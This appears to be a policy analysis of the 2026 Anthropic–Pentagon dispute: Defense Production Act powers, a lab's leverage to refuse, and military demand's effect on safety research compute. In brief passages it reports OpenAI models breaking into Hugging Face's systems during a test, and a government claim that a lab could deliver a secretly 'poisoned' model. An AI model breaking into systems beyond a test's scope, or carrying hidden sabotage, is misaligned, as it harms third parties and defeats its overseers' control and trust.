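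The allocation argument is weaker than the broad wording suggests. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide limited supplies of copper and aluminum between military and civilian producers. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude was about how it was allowed to use the model, not how much of it was available. An order that rewrote one lab's contract would also be hard to reconcile with Commerce's duty to spread the burden of allocation among suppliers.

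A lab's earlier contracts would affect its chances of resisting an order to supply a model. OpenAI and Google have accepted "any lawful use" terms, so they would find it harder to claim that they never supply a model on that basis. Anthropic refused those terms and can still make that claim.

### Retraining the model

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The rules let a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed," though Commerce can again direct otherwise. The law firm Jones Walker argues that removing built-in safety produces a fundamentally different system that could behave unpredictably in targeting or surveillance.

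The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model. It could also point to 2020, when President Trump used Title I to direct General Motors to make ventilators, which it didn't normally produce. But General Motors had already begun preparing to make them with a ventilator company, so the order didn't test whether the act can force an unwilling company into a new line of work.

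James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, is the main authority on this question. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Baker argued that the Defense Production Act could have substantial uses for AI. But Rozenshtein cites Baker's view that if Congress meant to make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily supply, the law should say so clearly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read the act more broadly.

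The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones are the closest comparison. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer." The Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis, since it expressly allows some compulsion. A judge might still hesitate to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its product.

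An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce. The act can require work only from someone capable of doing it, and Anthropic's position was that no current model is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic removed Claude's refusals and the model then chose the wrong targets, it would be difficult to tell whether the company had disobeyed the order or the task was impossible. The act also excludes employment contracts, so an order binding Anthropic would not stop its engineers from resigning.

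### Essential and a security risk

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with either a Defense Production Act order or a supply chain designation. These threats conflicted, because the order would have assumed that the Pentagon needed Anthropic to supply Claude for the national defense, while the designation assumed that having Claude endangered it. The California court treated the threat of an order as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage.

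The government could try to reconcile the two positions by arguing that a valuable product can have an unreliable supplier, and that an order could make the supply more dependable by removing the supplier's right to object. A government might take roughly the same approach to the only factory that makes an important part if the owner threatened to close it.

That explanation works better for dropping contract terms than for retraining. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a secretly "poisoned" model. If officials believed that, ordering the company to produce a new model would have given it a chance to poison it. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from," which makes it harder to call Claude essential.

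As of December 2026, the Pentagon would still have to lift its own exclusion of Anthropic, or make an exception, before the government could order the company to supply Claude.

### What Biden's reporting order established

President Biden was the first to use the Defense Production Act for AI, in an executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of powerful models to report on their training, safety tests and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). President Trump revoked it at the start of his second term, before any court had ruled on this use of the act.

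Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information, rather than on the act's Title I powers over contracts. The order makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all. But it doesn't establish that the government can make a lab sell a model, change its terms or alter its training, because requiring a lab to describe a product is much less intrusive than requiring the lab to supply it.

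Even the reporting requirement in Biden's AI order was open to challenge. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act. The act lets the government collect information to administer the act and to study the industrial base, but Biden's order also addressed discrimination, disinformation and other social harms. Mehra would require a concrete link to defense capability, a specific threat and a tangible defense need.

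By that standard, the Pentagon's demand had a better basis than Biden's order, because it concerned a model the military was already using. Mehra criticizes broad readings of the act but still thinks the president could require developers to train models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. However, Mehra doesn't discuss forcing a developer to remove a safeguard it considers necessary, and noted in January 2025 that AI was not in short supply.

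Mandatory government safety testing would raise a similar problem. Trump's June 2026 order on evaluating frontier models set up a voluntary system. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the act gives no clear basis for requiring such testing when a model has little direct connection to a specific defense effort.

### Clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they read an old or vague law as giving the executive branch a major new power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power an agency claimed. Rozenshtein also cites the court's 2026 decision against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

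Anthropic could argue that no president had used the act this way in more than 75 years, and that control over how AI companies design their models is a major power. The government would reply that the act explicitly authorizes the president to direct private industry for defense. Mehra adds that courts are less likely to apply the doctrine when a law supports powers the president already has, such as those over foreign affairs. The government's argument seems persuasive for priority orders but much less so for retraining, which the act never mentions.

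During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that Truman had no authority to order it.

The Defense Production Act already allowed the government to requisition property, but only through set procedures. The government told the court that those procedures were too slow for the crisis, and Truman relied on his constitutional powers instead. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

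In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who made Anthropic accept a priority order would be acting with Congress's approval. Seizing its models without a statute would put the president closer to Truman's position, and perhaps in a weaker one, because Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953.

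### Free speech

If choosing how a model responds is expression, an order to retrain Claude would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by online platforms about what to show users are protected speech. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends to algorithmic decisions, and the case didn't concern AI models.

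The government could answer that it was buying a tool for its own use. Officers reading Claude's output on a classified network would know that Anthropic had objected, and the public version of Claude could stay the same. Anthropic's argument would be stronger if the order covered the public version, or if the Pentagon required the company to train Claude to defend particular opinions.

Anthropic would have a weaker speech claim if the government forced it to drop a contract term, because it could still publicly oppose the use. The free speech claim it won in California concerned retaliation for its criticism. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed jointly with groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported Anthropic's motion in that case, but the court didn't decide whether training a model is speech.

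### Compensation for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A rated order normally satisfies this requirement because the government pays the supplier's usual price. Compensation would matter more if the government demanded a copy of Claude's weights to retrain the model itself. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a frontier model's weights would probably qualify. Their value would be hard to calculate, since a lab's whole business can depend on keeping them secret.

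A lab that lost rented chips to a military order would have a weak claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a favorable contract for steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year. The Supreme Court denied compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. Courts could treat Anthropic's contracts with cloud providers the same way.

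The right to compensation also doesn't let an owner refuse to give up property. If the government has legal authority to take something and a way to pay for it, a lab can usually dispute only the price.

### Other emergency powers

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranked federal powers by their likely usefulness for overseeing AI. It put export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the more promising and the Communications Act among the less promising. Few of the powers it ranks could make a lab supply the military.

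| Power | What it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign access to a model, including by foreign nationals in the United States | Can block access but not compel supply |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency | Poorly suited to a dispute between a US lab and the Pentagon |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, in war or an emergency | Might reach hardware, but says nothing about training a model |
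| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | Mandatory orders for military articles and materials, and possession of a plant if its owner refuses | Written for physical goods |
| Conditions on federal funding | Labs that want the money | A lab can turn the money down |

Section 18 comes closest to the power Truman wanted, because it lets the government take over a plant after its owner refuses an order. It would fit a chip factory better than an AI lab. A model delivered over a network isn't obviously an article or a material, and seizing Anthropic's offices wouldn't give the government the data centers Anthropic rents.

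The government has already used export controls against Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, three days after the company released its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep them from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

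Some analysts said the controls were meant to keep Mythos from the Chinese government. Others criticized Commerce's opaque process for reversing them. Whatever the motive, a government that can block a lab's sales may be able to put heavy pressure on the lab even if it can't order it to change its model. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. Losing a tenth of that for 18 days would cost about $230 million, more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

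### What no court has decided

No court has decided whether the government can use Title I to obtain an AI model over a lab's objection. Courts also have not decided whether the power to set "conditions" lets the government override a usage restriction, whether the act can require a company to develop a new model, or whether the First Amendment protects choices about training. The steel seizure case and the Apple dispute offer guidance, but neither involved an order under Title I.

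The House reform bill wouldn't settle whether the government can use an order to change a supplier's terms or product, because the changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes don't address it.

If the Pentagon issued an order, a lab would probably comply under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. A judge could act within days. If the order required the lab to lift a usage restriction, the Pentagon might use the model for the disputed purpose before the judge ruled. An order to retrain the model would take longer to carry out, which would give a court more time to intervene.

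The government may not need to issue an order, because, as Baker observed, the availability of a legal power can be enough to get results through negotiation. The threat didn't work on Anthropic, but a lab with less money or more to lose from a long dispute might accept the Pentagon's terms without challenging them in court.

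## What gives a lab the power to refuse

Anthropic was able to turn down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because nearly all its income came from other customers. Its compute was less secure, since the companies that owned the chips it used also worked for the military. Any lab in this position has to weigh what it would lose by refusing against the value of the restriction it wants to keep.

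### A simple test

Refusing pays if:

**value of keeping the restriction > lost contract + (probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation)**

Retaliation here means anything the government does beyond ending the contract, such as excluding the lab from other companies' military work. The value of the restriction includes any harm the lab expects it to prevent and the customers and employees the lab would keep by refusing to give in. Nobody can measure that value precisely, but the right side of the inequality gives a minimum for it.

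The 2025 Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million over two years. Estimates of the cost of retaliation varied widely. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that at a March hearing, Anthropic's lawyer gave a range for lost 2026 revenue that started in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The company also told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" that year if all the government's measures stood. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), insiders put the loss at tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts over several years.

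The table picks one figure from each estimate and shows how much the restriction would have to be worth.

| Assumed cost of retaliation | If retaliation has a 10% chance | If it has a 50% chance | If it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.23 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $20 billion | $2.2 billion | $10.2 billion | $20.2 billion |

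The contract matters only when retaliation is unlikely or mild. The last column was the most realistic when Dario Amodei refused on February 26, because Hegseth had already told him what would happen if he did.

These figures are revenue, and the lost profit would be somewhat lower. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so it would save roughly 15 cents for each dollar of revenue it lost and still owe most of its other costs. But it could also sell the freed capacity to someone else, so a lab with customers waiting loses less from a cancellation than one with idle chips. Particle News reports that customer demand had strained Anthropic's compute supply.

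### What Anthropic actually lost

The losses Anthropic's lawyer described in March were small. A financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract in half because of the dispute. These total $55 million, about seven hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A pharmaceutical company had also asked to shorten its contract by 10 months.

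Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft prospectus in June. Mowshowitz reports that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than in the first half of the year. A $3 billion loss would have been about 9% of revenue for the first nine months.

This growth doesn't show that the company exaggerated, because the March injunction blocked most of the government's measures. No one knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to weaker Anthropic models and stronger competition.

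After it received the formal designation, Anthropic also tried to limit the damage by telling customers that, under the law, the measure covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But this couldn't help every customer. The design software company Figma uses Claude for AI features that it sells to federal agencies, and it told investors in May that the dispute could hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Such a company has a reason to look for another model even if it has no complaint about Claude.

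### Retaliation that doesn't need a contract

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic can therefore easily give up the government as a customer, but the government still has power over the company as a regulator.

Anthropic described this exposure in the registration statement it published in October 2026, in which about 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists possible consequences of the company's public positions, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavorable visa decisions for its staff. The company also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and warned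 that the Commerce Department could bring back export controls on its models.

One of the risks Anthropic named is antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom. Even without a stated connection to the Pentagon, an investigation could delay a new deal for computing capacity.

The company could also lose commercial sales because of the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Companies disclose even remote risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the list is a poor guide to how likely each risk is.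 Anthropic said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

A lab that had never sold to the military could face most of the same measures. Staying out of defense work therefore reduces the first term on the right side of the inequality but may not reduce the second by much.

### When the suppliers are defense contractors

Having several compute suppliers protects a lab well against accidents and commercial disputes, but much less against a government that can threaten all of them at once.

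Suppose a lab rents capacity from four providers, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it during a dispute. If the providers decide independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.16%. If they all respond to the same government order in the same way, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single provider. Anthropic's position in February was closer to the second case, because Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company covered every military contractor.

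Some suppliers are more exposed to government pressure than others. SpaceX said in its prospectus that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business, and it can end Anthropic's contract on 90 days' notice.

Amazon and Google have a stronger reason to stay, because they own part of Anthropic. The State of AI puts Google's reported stake at about 14%. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic is seeking, that stake would be worth roughly $196 billion, far more than Google could expect to earn from the Pentagon in the near future.

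A lab that owned its data centers would still need chips, grid connections and permits. Ownership helps most in a sudden dispute, because no landlord can evict the lab.

### Google's choices since Project Maven

Google owns most of the chips that Google DeepMind uses, so an outside compute provider with military contracts can't easily shut down the lab. Google has also refused the Pentagon before. Project Maven began in 2017 to use commercial AI to identify targets and produce other battlefield intelligence, with Google as the main industry partner. Toh and Mullins write that thousands of Google employees protested and the company withdrew the following year.

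In 2018, Google had little to lose and something to gain by leaving its Pentagon contract. According to leaked internal emails, the contract was worth $15 million at first, and Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion that year. The Pentagon took no public action against Google, and many of the engineers Google wanted to keep opposed the work.

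Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir took over, and Amazon, Microsoft and the computer vision company Clarifai also worked on it. Google's refusal did little to prevent the use of AI in targeting, though its own engineers no longer worked on the program.

Google then published AI principles in June 2018 that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. But its cloud business wanted government customers, and in 2022 it won a share of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon added Gemini to its GenAI.mil portal that December, and Google agreed to classified use in April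 2026.

By then Google had much more to lose from a refusal than it did in 2018. It had cloud contracts at stake, and it was also dealing with the Justice Department, which had won antitrust rulings against it over search and online advertising. There is no public evidence that Google accepted the Pentagon's terms out of fear of retaliation, and it may simply have wanted the business. Either way, a lab with secure compute can still choose to drop a restriction, as Google did.

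Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions of Project Maven. The government responded very differently in the two cases, though, since Google later won Pentagon work on a large scale.

### What employees changed in 2026

In late February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried to repeat the success of 2018 by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that asked their leaders to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. If every leading lab had kept those limits, the Pentagon would have had no comparable model to switch to. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within days.

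Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over that deal in March. By then the company had tightened its surveillance clause in response to public criticism, so her resignation can't explain the change. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead with it.

No lab gave up a Pentagon contract because of these protests. The protests probably contributed to the criticism that led OpenAI to amend its terms, and they had some effect in court. Thirty-eight people working on AI at major companies filed a brief arguing that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. The California court cited the brief when it found that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking out.

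Staff had less influence in 2026 than in 2018, probably because Google was protecting a small contract in 2018, while by 2026 the labs were competing for a long-term role in national security. Employees who object can move to Anthropic, which makes a threat to resign more believable. But a company may decide that the contract is worth losing a few of them.

### Who can make the company give in

A lab's managers can keep a costly restriction only if the lab's owners let them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives the directors a legal basis for accepting some loss of profit.

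Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company will divide control when it sells stock to the public:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- The seven founders, through a single special share, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.
- Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

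Because of the last arrangement, a compute supplier such as Amazon or Google probably can't vote out Anthropic's managers, though it can press the company through a cloud contract. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he sees it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. In practice, then, the founders have most of the say over whether to keep a restriction.

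Founder control lets managers act on their convictions without much fear of outside shareholders, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of its votes, and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Investors have so far tolerated Anthropic's position. Some voiced concerns after the February announcements, but by the end of May the company had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. A public listing could make the pressure more visible, because the share price would respond immediately to a hostile post from the president.

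The government could also try to take control of a lab. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives a simple example in which a government takes all 100 million of a company's shares at $2 each and so gets control for $200 million in compensation. Porcaro suggests that the government might get Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion target.

The founders' special share and the trust's shares carry control of Anthropic but no right to its profits. If the government seized these shares, it could argue that they have almost no market value, while Anthropic would reply that control of a company this large can't be worth so little. The government would need legal authority for the seizure, and no existing law clearly provides it.

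### How much the government needs the model

A government that depends on a lab has a reason not to punish it for refusing. In March, insiders told Axios that Claude was far better for warfare than any other model and that competitors could need months to come close. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which suggests the same dependence.

The Pentagon used that time to reduce its dependence. By mid-June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. A lab has some bargaining power when replacing its models takes most of a year, but it loses much of that power once the government starts paying for alternatives.

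A new model can restore a lab's power to refuse. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered first for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, in talks described in the court record as "productive and constructive." According to news reports from about the same time, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

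These talks suggest that officials were willing to pursue a capability they wanted despite the contract dispute. Anthropic also made cooperation easy by committing substantial resources to the cybersecurity work at no cost to national security customers. It had not changed its position on the two restrictions. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic had said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change that position.

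The government's dependence on a lab also puts the lab at risk, because a government that can't find a substitute has more reason to compel the lab than to let it go. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the phase-out, and Hegseth had raised the Defense Production Act three days earlier. A lab is probably safest when its model is useful enough that officials want to keep talking with the lab, but not so essential that they feel they have to take the model.

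A refusal also achieves less when a competitor is likely to supply the model instead. Suppose a lab values preventing a certain military use at $2 billion but thinks there is a 90% chance that a competitor will supply the model. Its refusal then prevents an expected $200 million of harm. If refusing costs $1.7 billion, as in the middle of the table, the lab needs another $1.5 billion of value to justify it, from its reputation, its ability to keep staff, or its own wish not to take part.

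### Public protection or private veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." One objection to a lab having such power is that voters can't remove its executives. Another is that a different company might use the same power for a purpose most people would reject, such as refusing to help defend an ally.

Anthropic's supporters see its limits as protecting people who aren't party to the contract. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief on why the company's advocacy for limits on domestic surveillance matters. They described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it. Someone whose location records end up in such a system can't negotiate its terms and may never learn about it. If Congress hasn't set a limit, the supplier may be the only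 party outside the government able to insist on one.

Amodei denied that Anthropic's refusal was a veto. In his February 26 statement, he said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere, so it wasn't a veto in any ordinary sense.

The charge becomes more convincing as a lab's model becomes harder to replace. If only one company can supply a capability, its refusal decides whether the military has that capability at all. This dependence lets the lab refuse safely, but it also strengthens the case against letting the lab decide. Timing also matters, because the government has a chance to find another supplier if a lab states its limits before signing, but not if the lab adds a limit during an operation.

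The two restrictions also rest on different kinds of authority. Anthropic had tested Claude and could reasonably claim to know better than the Pentagon whether the model was reliable enough to control weapons without a human. The company has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance Americans should accept. There it acted on its values, as any company may when it chooses what to sell, but elected lawmakers have a much better claim to decide the question for everyone.

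## What defense demand does to safety research budgets

A lab that refuses military work can keep its usage restrictions, but refusing doesn't protect its research from a shortage of compute. A safety research budget is the money, staff and compute a lab devotes to making its models less likely to cause harm. Military demand could shrink this budget, redirect it or add a little to it. Labs publish too little for outsiders to measure these effects directly. The best-documented precedent is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for safety, which by most accounts it did not keep.

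### What the labs disclose

The most specific recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic sorted its work using best-effort labels. The company treats its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload."

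Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. If 6% was typical of those six months, safety compute cost about $580 million, or $22 million a week, excluding salaries. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 6% comes from a single week and the two figures may define research differently.

Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is smaller. Gan calculates that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was research, safety work took 4 to 5% of the total. In 2024, researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for labs to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use.

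Staff numbers have become a less useful measure of a lab's capacity for safety research. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research," according to Nolan. A lab that works this way can do less research when it has fewer chips, even if no staff leave.

The size of a lab's safety budget also depends on what the lab counts as safety. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves, but it isn't research into the causes. If such a system covered half of a lab's compute, it would add 10% to the lab's total compute use, about twice the share that Anthropic gives to all its safety work. A lab that counts monitoring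 as safety could therefore report a much larger safety budget without doing any more research.

No government rule in the United States fills this gap. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

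### Four ways military demand could change the budget

Defense purchases at their current scale probably raise average compute prices by only a few percent, but a rated order could take a large block of chips from one lab. In either case, the lab's managers decide how much of the shortage falls on safety research.

Military deployments can draw staff away from safety research. OpenAI has promised that staff with security clearances will help oversee its models on classified networks. The people best qualified to do this are often those who study refusals, filters and model failures. If a lab moved four of its 40 safety researchers to a Pentagon deployment, it could still report a safety staff of 40, even though its research staff had shrunk by a tenth.

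Some of that time might produce useful research, because staff can learn from failures in real use. But secrecy limits this benefit. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and researchers who see classified failures may not be able to publish what they learn.

A military contract or grant could pay for safety work, but the known contracts are small. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards was capped at $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Even if Anthropic had received the full amount and spent it all on safety compute, it would have added only about 9% to the estimate above. Losing the contract didn't force Anthropic to cut safety spending either. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

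Defense demand shifts safety research toward what the armed forces need, which is models that work reliably, resist attack and run on isolated networks. This research can make civilian models safer too. A theft-resistant data center, for example, protects a model from criminals as well as foreign spies.

But a reliable model can still be unsafe. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with minimal refusals, and a model that consistently follows every instruction could follow a harmful one. Military customers also have less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might hide its aims from its developers, unless they expect the problem in systems they will soon use.

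### Who absorbs a loss of compute

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 45 to serve customers, 45 to develop more capable models and 10 for safety research. A military order then takes 5 units.

The last column of the table uses the curve in Gan's economic model to estimate how much more slowly safety knowledge would grow. The model assumes that half of this growth needs no dedicated compute and that the rest rises with the square root of safety compute.

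| How the lab shares the loss | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Slowdown in safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 45 | 45 | 10 | None |
| Every use takes the same percentage cut | 42.75 | 42.75 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Customers lose nothing, and all research takes the same percentage cut | 45 | 40.9 | 9.1 | 2% |
| Safety research absorbs everything | 45 | 45 | 5 | 15% |
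| Capability research absorbs everything | 45 | 40 | 10 | None |

A military order barely affects safety research if managers cut all compute budgets proportionally, but it halves safety research's compute if they protect everything else. The 15% slowdown depends on an unmeasured assumption about how much safety learning depends on compute. If all of it did, with the same square-root returns, halving the compute would slow safety learning by 29%.

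A temporary cut can also do lasting damage. In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking compute from customers to give safety a steady, higher share reduces this to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early reduces it to 51% for the same total loss of customer service, because knowledge gained early protects against all the later dangers. These probabilities come from assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the argument about timing applies more generally. A lab that postpones safety experiments during a shortage doesn't fully make up for the delay by running them later.

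A lab might not protect its customers at the expense of research. Anthropic told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity and that it was "first and foremost a research lab." Gan infers that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy so that it can keep more for research. If so, customers might bear part of a shortage caused by military demand. That would leave more compute for research as a whole, but managers could still favor work on the next model over work on its safety.

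### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than any human. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years."

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of a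 *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2%.

The wording made the pledge hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered a research topic rather than a particular team. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue it still has time to comply.

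The pledge has also shrunk relative to OpenAI's total compute. The company's capacity grew more than ninefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, so a fifth of its 2023 capacity was only about 2% of its 2025 capacity. That share would be larger if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, when a lab grows this fast, a fixed amount of compute becomes a much smaller share of the total, which pledging a percentage of current compute would prevent.

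The team's compute also depended on influence inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments over its compute allocation. In November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five people told Kahn that the compute problems got worse after that, though another said they had existed from the start.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI would focus more on testing models already in development and less on theoretical work about future ones. By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person across most tasks) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

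Two years later OpenAI did give up compute and time for safety. In August 2026 it said it had paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Constantin, it did so because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and because it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules. OpenAI also said it wouldn't bill customers for the new monitoring. The company found resources for safety when it faced an immediate danger, after failing to protect them for a long-term research program.

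The Superalignment shortage came more than a year before OpenAI's first $200 million Pentagon award, so that contract can't have caused it. A military contract could still cause a similar shortage. A team preparing a model for the Pentagon's 30-day deadline has a stronger immediate claim on spare chips than a team running an experiment with no customer. If a rated order took chips mid-quarter, the lab would probably give up its flex capacity first.

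### Whether research topics are already shifting

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, has moved toward security during 2026. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of some ambitious security research by four and a half months to put the same resources into general hardening of its systems. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms.

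On the same day, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which included checking its training data against the principles it wants Claude to follow. It said that a special review of that data had found nothing its existing checks missed, and that it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. The five remaining goals with deadlines cover security, investigations of misuse, monitoring of internal AI development, and two policy proposals, but not alignment research.

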